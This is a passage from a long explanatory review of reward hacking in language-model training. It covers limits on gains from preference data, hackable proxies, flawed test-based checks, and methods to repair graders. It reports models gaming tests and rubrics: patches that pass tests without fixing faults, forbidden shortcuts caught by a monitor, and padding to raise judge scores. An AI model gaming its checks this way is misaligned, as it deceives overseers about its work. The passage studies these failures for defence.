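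3. Take any positive number $t$. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(\text{quality}-\mu)}$ over all the suitable compared answers, because that sum includes the best one.
4. For a bell curve, the average of $e^{t(\text{quality}-\mu)}$ is $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. With at most $2pM$ such terms on average, the average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
5. By a standard result, Jensen's inequality, $e$ raised to $t$ times the average of $Z$ cannot exceed the average of $e^{tZ}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$, the average of $Z$ is at most $\log(1+2pM)/t + t\sigma^2/2$.
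6. This holds for every $t$, so we can choose the one that gives the lowest limit, $t=\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}/\sigma$. The limit is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

A similar argument gives the limit that depends on the KL budget. The starting model picks answers without regard to their quality, so its average gain is zero. A general inequality limits how much an average can change when the underlying distribution changes by a KL divergence of $K$. Here it limits the average gain to at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$, and choosing $t$ to minimize this gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Both limits always apply, so the average gain can't exceed the lower one.

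If $p = 0.01$, each answer suits one prompt in a hundred. With 10,000 comparisons, $2pM$ is 200 and the logarithm of 201 is 5.30, which caps the gain at $3.26\sigma$. With 1,000,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 9.90 and the cap is $4.45\sigma$, so a hundred times as much data raises the cap by 37%. Doubling the first cap would take about 82 billion comparisons.

In the same example, with 10,000 comparisons, raising the KL budget (the limit on how far the model may move from the starting model) above 5.3 does not raise the ceiling on the gain, and Aouad and colleagues warn that moving further risks overoptimisation. They also prove that well-chosen comparisons can bring the gain within a constant factor of the ceiling if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. This condition holds in the example for a million comparisons but not for 10,000.

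To test the formula, they used a gold-standard grader with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels, and had each one pick the best of $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For each amount of training data, they recorded the highest average quality across all values of $n$. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the results for the smallest grader, where 1 is a perfect fit.

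| Peak gain grows in line with | Fit ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theorem predicts | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The experiment is good evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, since $\log M$ fits almost as well here, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. With the two larger graders, however, the predicted formula beat all three alternatives by statistically significant margins. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling and a calculation that approximates the exact solution of the training objective, rather than training a learner, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

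### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

Perhaps a developer could avoid the problem by finding a proxy that is incomplete but harmless. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when such proxies exist in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy unhackable if no change that raises its score can lower true quality.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it gives no reward for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of clean rooms above a better one.

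This depends on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it alone. Suppose it can also act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the owner's true measure. One that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure, so the worse robot now scores higher on the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. If the available behaviours can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them all exactly as true quality does, or if one of the two measures rates them all the same. This holds even among behaviours that score close to the maximum. A language model's behaviour can vary continuously because training can adjust its word probabilities by tiny amounts. Useful unhackable proxies exist when the set of possible behaviours is finite, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*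 (2026) shows that the original theorem needs an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case.

A learned grader can also be badly wrong without any sign of it in its training loss. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, consider labellers who compare answers that used a web search only with each other, and answers from memory only with each other. Adding three points to every search answer and subtracting three from every memory answer changes none of the score differences that the grader was trained on. The grader's loss therefore stays as low as it can go, as it would with a shift of thirty points. The three-point shift raises search answers by six points relative to memory answers. If the starting model searched half the time and searching made no difference to quality, a model trained against this grader to the exact solution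 with $\beta = 1$ would search 99.8% of the time.

They also show that the damage from such errors depends exponentially on the error divided by the penalty strength $\beta$. Suppose the starting model gives a particular bad answer once in 10,000 times, and the grader scores that answer five points above everything else. At the exact solution, the learner gives this answer 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$.

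### What the argument assumes

A hackable proxy is one that could mislead training. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy counts as hackable even if the only behaviour it underrates is one that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise criticises the definition as clearly too restrictive.

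An inaccurate score need not cause a decline either. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Harm depends on whether the errors favour bad answers that the learner can reach. Wahi adds that distance from the starting model is an unreliable guide to this, since a learner can move far in a direction where the grader is accurate, or a short way into a nearby error.

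Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that if a grader's average error on the starting model's answers is small enough, a model trained with it will be nearly as good as one trained with a perfect grader. The weaker the KL penalty, the smaller the error has to be. In practice, training tends to fall short of the exact solution. In their safety experiment, that solution would have raised the proxy score by 2.76 points, but the best reinforcement-learning run raised it by 2.12.

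The theorem about comparisons makes the more debatable assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of the rest, so a comparison between two answers reveals nothing about a third. People who expect principles to carry over to new cases believe almost the opposite. They think a model that already has a concept of honesty can learn from one comparison how to judge many others. Aouad and colleagues allow for this only through $p$, which they describe as a stylised measure of how well the comparisons generalise across prompts. Their experiment partly answers the objection, because the graders were pretrained language models and still showed sharply diminishing returns. However, these graders learned only from comparisons, without written principles.

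The square-root formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the exact gain in the proxy score is $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, and they reject the square root as a general law. The two formulas agree when scores follow a bell curve, so the choice between them matters for graders whose scores are distributed differently, such as those that give most answers the same mark.

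Even where the theorem applies, it sets a limit on improvement and doesn't predict a collapse. An answer $3.26\sigma$ above average is better than 99.9% of what the starting model in the example would produce. Evidence of a decline comes from experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, who kept the grader fixed while the learner changed. Their calculations suggest that developers could delay the decline by collecting new comparisons and retraining the grader.

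Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that graders with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size. If so, a grader's accuracy before a model is trained against it gives some indication of how well it will hold up. The study may understate the problem, though, because its gold-standard grader was a reward model of the same general design as the graders being tested, and may itself make errors that a person would notice.

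Wang and colleagues expect reward hacking to get worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues did not find this when they compared learners with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger learner started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between its proxy and gold-standard scores was about the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither learner could deliberately manipulate the grader. Gao and colleagues caution that their curves may not hold for models that can.

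## The view that training should reward checked outcomes instead

If training can teach a model to exploit the errors in any learned grader, one remedy is to stop using learned graders. People who hold this view would reward a model only for checked outcomes, such as a proof that compiles, a program that passes its tests or a number that matches the known answer.

The view is most persuasive on new cases. A reward model can misjudge an unfamiliar answer because it learned from familiar ones. A program that checks whether the final answer is 42 doesn't learn from examples, so unfamiliar working doesn't make it less accurate. The answer's length and tone don't affect the result either.

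### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the usual training loop but replaces the grader with a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known example, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. In mathematics, it had to put its final answer in a set place so that a program could compare it with the known answer. In programming, software ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

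Leaving format aside, suppose that each answer earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If four of the 16 answers pass, each passing answer has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If only one passes, its $A_i$ is 3.87, so a rare success on a hard question has the strongest effect. This is useful if the check is right and harmful if it is wrong. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from the question.

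DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, producing about 5.3 million answers in total. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.001$), and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current learner every 400 steps, so there was little to keep the learner near its starting point. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The competition problems have known answers, so the learner's improvement can be checked without trusting an AI grader.

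DeepSeek-AI chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because its researchers had observed that such models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model would also have needed a lot of computation and complicated the process.

The DeepSeek team did use reward models later, when they turned DeepSeek-R1-Zero's method into a general assistant, DeepSeek-R1. One reward model scored helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another scored safety and was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The team kept the preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data at similar lengths, which makes it harder for a reward model to grade by length. They still used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that more steps might lead to reward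 hacking.

Mathematical proofs are a stricter check than test cases because they can show that a program behaves as specified on all inputs, not just the ones tested. *Vero* (2026) asks AI agents to write software along with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. It counts a task as solved only if the agent proves every part of the specification, because partial scores can come mostly from the easy parts and a missing proof may mean that the code violates the specification. Even a complete proof doesn't show that the specification describes what the user wanted.

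### How a check can be wrong

The main objection to this view is that a specification can differ from what the user wanted. The Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that tests, rubrics and reward models are all proxies for human intent. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models and trains them with such checks, points out that people often can't say everything they expect from a program until they see one that gets something wrong.

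A check can reject good work or accept bad work. The first error penalises the learner for a correct answer, and the second rewards it for a wrong one. The share of bad answers that a check accepts is its false-pass rate. It differs from the share of accepted answers that are bad, which also depends on how often the learner succeeds. If a share $q$ of the learner's answers is good, and the check accepts a share $a$ of the good answers and a share $f$ of the bad ones, then

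$$\text{share of accepted answers that are bad} = \frac{(1-q)f}{qa+(1-q)f}$$

Suppose a check accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the answers are good, about 20% of those that pass are bad. On harder tasks, where only 2% of the answers are good, about 84% of those that pass are bad, even though the check's error rates are the same. A check that works well on ordinary tasks may therefore mostly reward bad answers on the hardest ones.

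### Checks that reject good work

The best evidence on the first error comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. In each task, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before it was repaired, then writes a patch (a change to the code). Software runs two sets of tests on the patch. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while the other checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Three software engineers reviewed every task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

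OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct patch might not have. For example, one task's tests required a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

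The 59.4% figure applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty. It amounts to 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated.

A test so strict that only the original repair passes will reject other correct repairs. It also favors a model that remembers the original over one that works out its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that models from three companies could reproduce details of some repairs or task descriptions from memory. A model that passes such a task may be relying on memory rather than skill.

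OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. According to OpenAI, the best models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, found that roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks use tests from real software projects, whose developers wrote the tests to check one particular repair, not every repair that might work.

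Developers can remove faulty tasks before training. The Qwen Team built an LLM judge that inspects each task, its code and its tests, and then trained a model on the tasks that passed. The training rewards still came from tests, but an AI grader had selected which tests were used. The model improved on two of three benchmarks and did about as well on the third. The judge was much better at recognising unclear instructions than at telling whether the tests matched the instructions. Its best scores, on a 100-point scale that combines precision and recall, were about 95 and 81 respectively.

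### Checks that accept bad work

A common check in computer security tests only whether an input that used to crash a program still does. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study of 112 real security bugs in 84 projects. The researchers also ran tests that the projects' maintainers (the people who look after the code) had written for the original patches. Patches by the newest Claude model in the study stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. A model rewarded for stopping the crash would have received full reward for many patches that left the flaw in place or broke something else. The maintainers' tests aren't perfect either, and in one case a correct patch failed them because a test the AI had added conflicted with theirs.

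METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with the judgement of maintainers. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure, so an approval rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

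Maintainers rejected some of these patches because they didn't fix the fault or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style, so the rejected half weren't all faulty. The models also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human developer usually would. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now about a year old. The comparison is better evidence that tests cover only part of what maintainers want than of how often tests accept a faulty patch.

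Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem, then ran each passing patch alongside the original repair to see whether the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a passing patch that behaved differently on 22.4% of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models faced the same tests, so the rate of false passes depends on the model as well as the tests.

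Some of these differences may be harmless. If we count only differences on inputs the task description mentions, the shares fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The attacking models had also seen the tests and part of the original repair, and they had been told to get past the tests.

A second experiment by Rajan is closer to ordinary training. He examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and so entered the training data of an open coding agent. Every patch's code differed from the reference repair, and 19.4% of the patches also behaved differently on a case that the task described. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong repairs, and with other AI reviewers the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person checked these verdicts, so the exact rate is uncertain.

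Supporters of checked outcomes can point out that some checks did much better. An AI system tried to get past the checks on 61 scientific tasks and failed every time. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, AI reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches wrong. But tightening a loose check can make it reject correct work. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch bad patches, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the original, correct repair.

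### When the learner outgrows the check

According to the Qwen Team, coding agents can now produce complicated programs faster than anyone can verify that they do what the user wanted. The team thinks this is undermining computer scientists' long-held assumption that verifying a solution is easier than finding one. It wants checks that can run at the scale training requires, are faithful to the user's intent and are hard to exploit, and says that most existing checks manage only two of the three. Tests can run at scale and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants. LLM judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too expensive to use at scale.

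The team's main experiment shows how a check can lose its value during training. After removing known information leaks, the team rewarded a model, Qwen-Turbo, for passing tests. In an earlier analysis, the model had found a ready-made solution in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so the reward favoured looking for such solutions.

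The researchers then trained one version of the model with the tests alone and another with an added monitor. The monitor examined the whole record of each attempt and reduced the reward if the model had used a forbidden shortcut. At intervals during training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to forbid. The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The first column is the sum of the other two, which the team reports.

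| Training | Passed the tests | Passed, but flagged by the monitor | Passed without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 68.8% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Tests and monitor | 61.1% | 0.6% | 60.5% |

The first version is the better programmer when judged by tests alone, but it is worse by about 20 points without the flagged attempts. Late in its training, its rate of unflagged success fell sharply while its pass rate could stay high. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with learned reward models. Overoptimisation therefore occurred here even though the reward came from a set of tests and not from a learned AI grader.

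The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests, because the second version was trained to avoid the monitor's flags and the same kind of monitor then counted its shortcuts. Any shortcut the monitor missed would count as an honest success. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable, and that developers must keep improving the check along with the model. The experiment supports this for one family of models on programming tasks, but it doesn't establish that every check fails. For example, matching a number to a known answer leaves far less room for shortcuts than running tests on a large program.

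### What has no quick check

Programs cannot check most of what a constitution governs, such as whether a reply to a grieving person was tactful, a summary of a political dispute was fair or advice about leaving a job was wise. Bai and colleagues' principles about harmlessness, for example, have no known answers against which a program could compare a reply.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero became very good at mathematics but was weak in areas that its reward left out. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and at answering general questions. DeepSeek-AI says that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing.

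Other tasks do have a measurable outcome, but it arrives too late for training, which can't move to the next step until each answer has a result. If every step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had waited one day for its results, the run would have taken 28 years. Advice about a career or a chronic illness may take years to prove good or bad, and even then nobody knows how the alternative would have turned out. Even the much shorter delay of running software tests kept the DeepSeek researchers from doing much large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering.

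### How supporters would handle the rest

One reply is to break the work into parts that a program can check. A program can check the arithmetic in a dose and confirm that a cited study exists, even if it can't tell whether a medical answer is wise. DeepSeek-AI did something similar to reduce language mixing in its model's reasoning, by rewarding the share of words in the intended language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance got slightly worse. But an answer can get every checkable fact right and still mislead by leaving something out, and rewarding only those facts doesn't train the model to include what's missing.

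The Qwen Team's work on web pages shows how much can still depend on judgement after such a division. It broke each of 671 tasks into about 26 criteria and had an LLM judge mark them from the page's code and pictures. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with a correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Learners trained with judges that could not operate the page wrote increasingly long code to raise their scores. When software clicked through each page and the judge marked what happened, code length stayed stable and the learner did better on test tasks. The judge still decided the score, but based it partly on an observed result.

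Supporters can also wait for outcomes and use them in later training, or use a smaller number of checked tasks to correct a grader. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant and looked for signs of whether each reply had helped. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages gave no clear verdict, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks. But an LLM judge had to interpret the messages, and users are sometimes satisfied with replies that don't serve them well, particularly when bad advice causes harm only later.

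The remaining option is to train less on tasks whose outcomes can't be checked. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek-AI used examples labelled by people and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Those steps were part of the final training stage, over which DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy hardly changed. AlpacaEval tests how well users would like a model's answers, so a short period of training with reward models may bring much of the benefit before reward hacking starts. However, AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge, and part of the gain may come from answers that appeal to AI graders in general. DeepSeek-AI regards longer training on tasks without a reliable reward as an unsolved problem.

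## The view that a grader can be kept reliable by repair

When answers can't be checked quickly, developers still need a grader that relies on judgement. A fourth group of researchers accepts that a fixed grader becomes less reliable as the learner finds its errors, and proposes to keep correcting it. In their view, the grader only has to be right about the answers the learner is producing now, which developers can inspect.

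Training also helps reveal what needs correcting in a grader. A learner trained with the earlier grader, which rewarded length instead of correctness, would soon write long wrong answers. Labels on those answers would expose the fault even if nobody had suspected it.

### Fresh labels on the learner's latest answers

The oldest repair is relabelling, in which people compare the learner's newest answers and the developer trains a new reward model on their choices before continuing to train the learner. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces the practice to work from 2020 and 2022 and describes it as effective but expensive and slow.

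*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the effect of repeatedly retraining a grader over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold-standard grader, replaced human labellers. In each round, a learner with 410 million parameters wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold-standard grader labelled them. The team then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, and optimised the learner against it.

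In the first round, the gold-standard score fell below zero once the learner had moved far from its starting model, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, not just the latest. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

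The learner needed repair as well as the grader, and restarting it from the original model in each round worked best. When the researchers kept training the same learner, its average gold-standard score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new reward models. Restarting avoids this problem but discards what the learner gained in earlier rounds.

Relabelling depends on the labellers being able to tell which new answer is better. In this experiment they always could, because the gold-standard grader's verdict defined which answer was better. Human labellers may not be able to tell on the hardest tasks.

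### Several graders at once

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that they make different mistakes. In 2023, Coste, Anwar and colleagues proposed pairing such ensembles with cautious optimisation. One cautious rule gives each answer the lowest of the models' scores, so a bad answer scores highly only if every model overrates it.

The benefit depends on how far the graders' errors overlap. If each grader's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $k$ graders has an error variance of

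$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

In the earlier example of picking the highest-scoring answer, only half of the winning score reflected real quality. With five graders whose errors are independent, the share rises to 83%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it rises to only 63%, and adding more graders can't raise it above 67%.

In a paper from the same year, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites both papers for the finding that reward models trained on the same data share systematic errors on unfamiliar answers, which ensembling alone can't correct.

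Wolf and colleagues tried combining the reward models from successive rounds, which had been trained on different answers. Averaging their scores was not significantly better than using the latest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round they performed nearly as well as training on all the comparisons.

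### Rubrics that change during training

Rewriting a rubric is quicker than collecting new human comparisons, because a language model can do it between training steps. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues for such rewriting in research tasks, where a fixed rubric can't adapt as the learner finds new evidence or tries new behaviour.

Li and colleagues propose CARE, a method that looks for a grader's faults among the highest-scoring answers, where they do the most harm. At each training step, an LLM judge compares the learner's top answer to a prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the top answer seems to exploit a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks the prohibition scores zero. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

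In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the answer be a script. The learner returned Python code. The judge compared the code with the reference answer and added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 300 steps and had Gemini 3 Pro compare its answers with GPT-4.1's. With fixed rubrics, Qwen's win rate peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the win rate reached 47% at step 300 and was still rising, and three repeat runs each reached 45%. CARE made each training step 41% longer.

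The reference answer was essential. Human reviewers checked 200 cases and agreed with the judge's decisions about reward hacking 99.1% of the time when the judge had a reference answer, and 67.1% when it didn't. When repairs were made without a reference answer, learners did worse on two of three benchmarks than learners trained with unchanged rubrics, so a repair made this way can be worse than no repair. The human review measured agreement with the judge's detections, so it gives little idea of how much reward hacking the judge missed.

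*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) addresses a more specific fault, in which a judge gives credit for something the answer doesn't contain. For example, one criterion required the learner to ask where a heart patient lived. The learner only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers and deleted the content that a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had given credit before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%.

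The repair has the judge score whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content, and supports that content, and counts only the lowest of the three scores. After each stage of training, a language model proposes clearer wording for the criteria. The system accepts a revision only if it keeps the original meaning and brings the judge closer to reference judgements on separate cases. On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions with known answers, learners trained this way scored 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than learners trained with an unrepaired judge. Because the answers are known, this is stronger evidence than another judge's approval, but it measures the learner's accuracy rather than the judge's and doesn't show which part of the method helped.

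Frequent revision also has risks. Shan and Shao warn that a rubric and a learner that change together can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift from their original purpose. *AMARIS* (2026), another system for rewriting rubrics, instructs its language model to avoid drastic changes while learning is going well, since they can destabilise the learner. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that these methods respond only to behaviour the learner has already shown. It proposes simulating attacks on each rubric and repairing the weaknesses before training begins.

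### Scoring each step on part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a grader's errors harder to exploit without having to find them first. At each training step, they drop a random share of the criteria and score every answer to the same prompt on those that remain. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the score only when that criterion is kept.

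Suppose that every criterion has a weight of 1 and the software drops each with probability 0.5. One answer beats its group's average by 0.8 points because it meets a single criterion that only a fifth of the group meets. An answer to another prompt also leads by 0.8, because it meets eight criteria, each of which 90% of its group meets. Both leads average 0.4 after dropout, but the first is either 0.8 or 0 at any step, while the second is between 0.3 and 0.5 in 71% of steps. Dropout therefore makes the training signal noisier for an answer that depends on one criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same reasoning applies to a very important criterion, such as recognising a heart attack.

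They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To measure quality independently, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge from another company, grade answers to new questions from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA with rubrics not used in training. The table shows the average scores it gave over steps 400 to 600, in per cent.

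| Learner and test | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The 8B learner's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The two peaks differed only slightly, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained nearly as much without dropout.

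Nearly all of these results come from single runs. Only one dropout setting was repeated, and the 4B learner's gain of 3.0 points in medicine disappeared in the second run, which scored 23.1, slightly below the result without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing, but they also depend on one AI judge.

### Rewriting the question with the rubric

Some questions are too open-ended for a precise rubric. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the question and the rubric together. Four strong models answer the original question, and a language model extracts the key points from their answers. The language model then writes a narrower question that can be answered well with one or two of those points. The rubric is based on a comparison of a strong model's answer with the learner's, and a filter keeps only questions that the learner passes 20% to 50% of the time.

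One original question asked what testosterone levels are safe in men. A simple rewrite asked for the upper limit in a 2018 guideline, and all four sample answers failed all six criteria, so the learner had nothing to learn from. QUBRIC instead described a powerlifter with an unusually high reading and asked for a consultant's assessment. Ten of the 13 criteria for this version separated the better answers from the worse ones.

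The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 rewritten questions, with the larger Qwen3-235B as the judge. This raised the model's score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, which compares models' answers in pairs, from 71.0 to 76.5. Training instead with rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. Training on the rewritten questions also raised the model's average score on three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, which were unlike the training questions, from 56.41 to 62.72 in a single run.

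Claude Sonnet 4 graded two of those three tests. The third, MuSR, needs no AI grader because software matches each answer to a known one, and the learner's score on it rose from 64.51 to 68.76. The learner's score fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3, on IFEval, a separate test that also uses software rather than an AI grader, in this case to check whether answers follow exact formatting instructions.

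QUBRIC repairs its rubrics before training and doesn't change them after that. This may give the learner fewer errors to exploit, but QUBRIC can't correct an error that the learner finds during training.

### Correcting a grader with checked tasks

Checked outcomes can also correct a grader that scores other kinds of work. For its 2025 model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI kept updating the grader for open-ended answers on tasks whose outcomes a program could check. These tasks steadily provide reliable corrections without human labels. The method assumes that what the grader learns from judging mathematics or code also helps it judge essays.

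More recent work tests critics on tasks that do have a measurable result. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic develops along with the learner and must base its advice strictly on the official score. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether an idea will improve a machine-learning system, which avoids having to try every idea. In one experiment, the critic supplied all of the learner's rewards, with no real trials. It judged each idea 16 times, and the learner earned a point if most of those judgements were that the idea would help.

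Repeated votes remove random mistakes but leave any mistake the critic makes every time. The critic in that experiment was also frozen, so it couldn't learn from the ideas that fooled it. Neither study shows that correcting a critic on checked tasks makes it more accurate about tact or fairness.

### Can repair keep up with the learner?

The main objection to repair is that developers can fix only the errors they notice, and they often rely on another AI grader to find them. An LLM judge detected the reward hacking in CARE, and another LLM judge measured the benefit of dropout. If these judges miss the same errors as the grader under repair, those errors remain and the measured quality still rises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the AI systems that wrote and applied QUBRIC's rubrics may make correlated errors.

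A stronger judge doesn't fully make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that a trained model could beat its starting version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lose to it when similar judges compared the answers without the rubric. The judges had applied the criteria well, but the rubric left out qualities such as factual precision and conciseness. A developer who tracked only the rubric score would not have known that the rubric needed repair.

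Supporters reply that a repair process only has to find the faults the learner exploits, and to find each one before it has been exploited for long. Timing matters because, in an idealised version of training that Li and colleagues analyse, each step multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's current score and $\eta$ is the step size.

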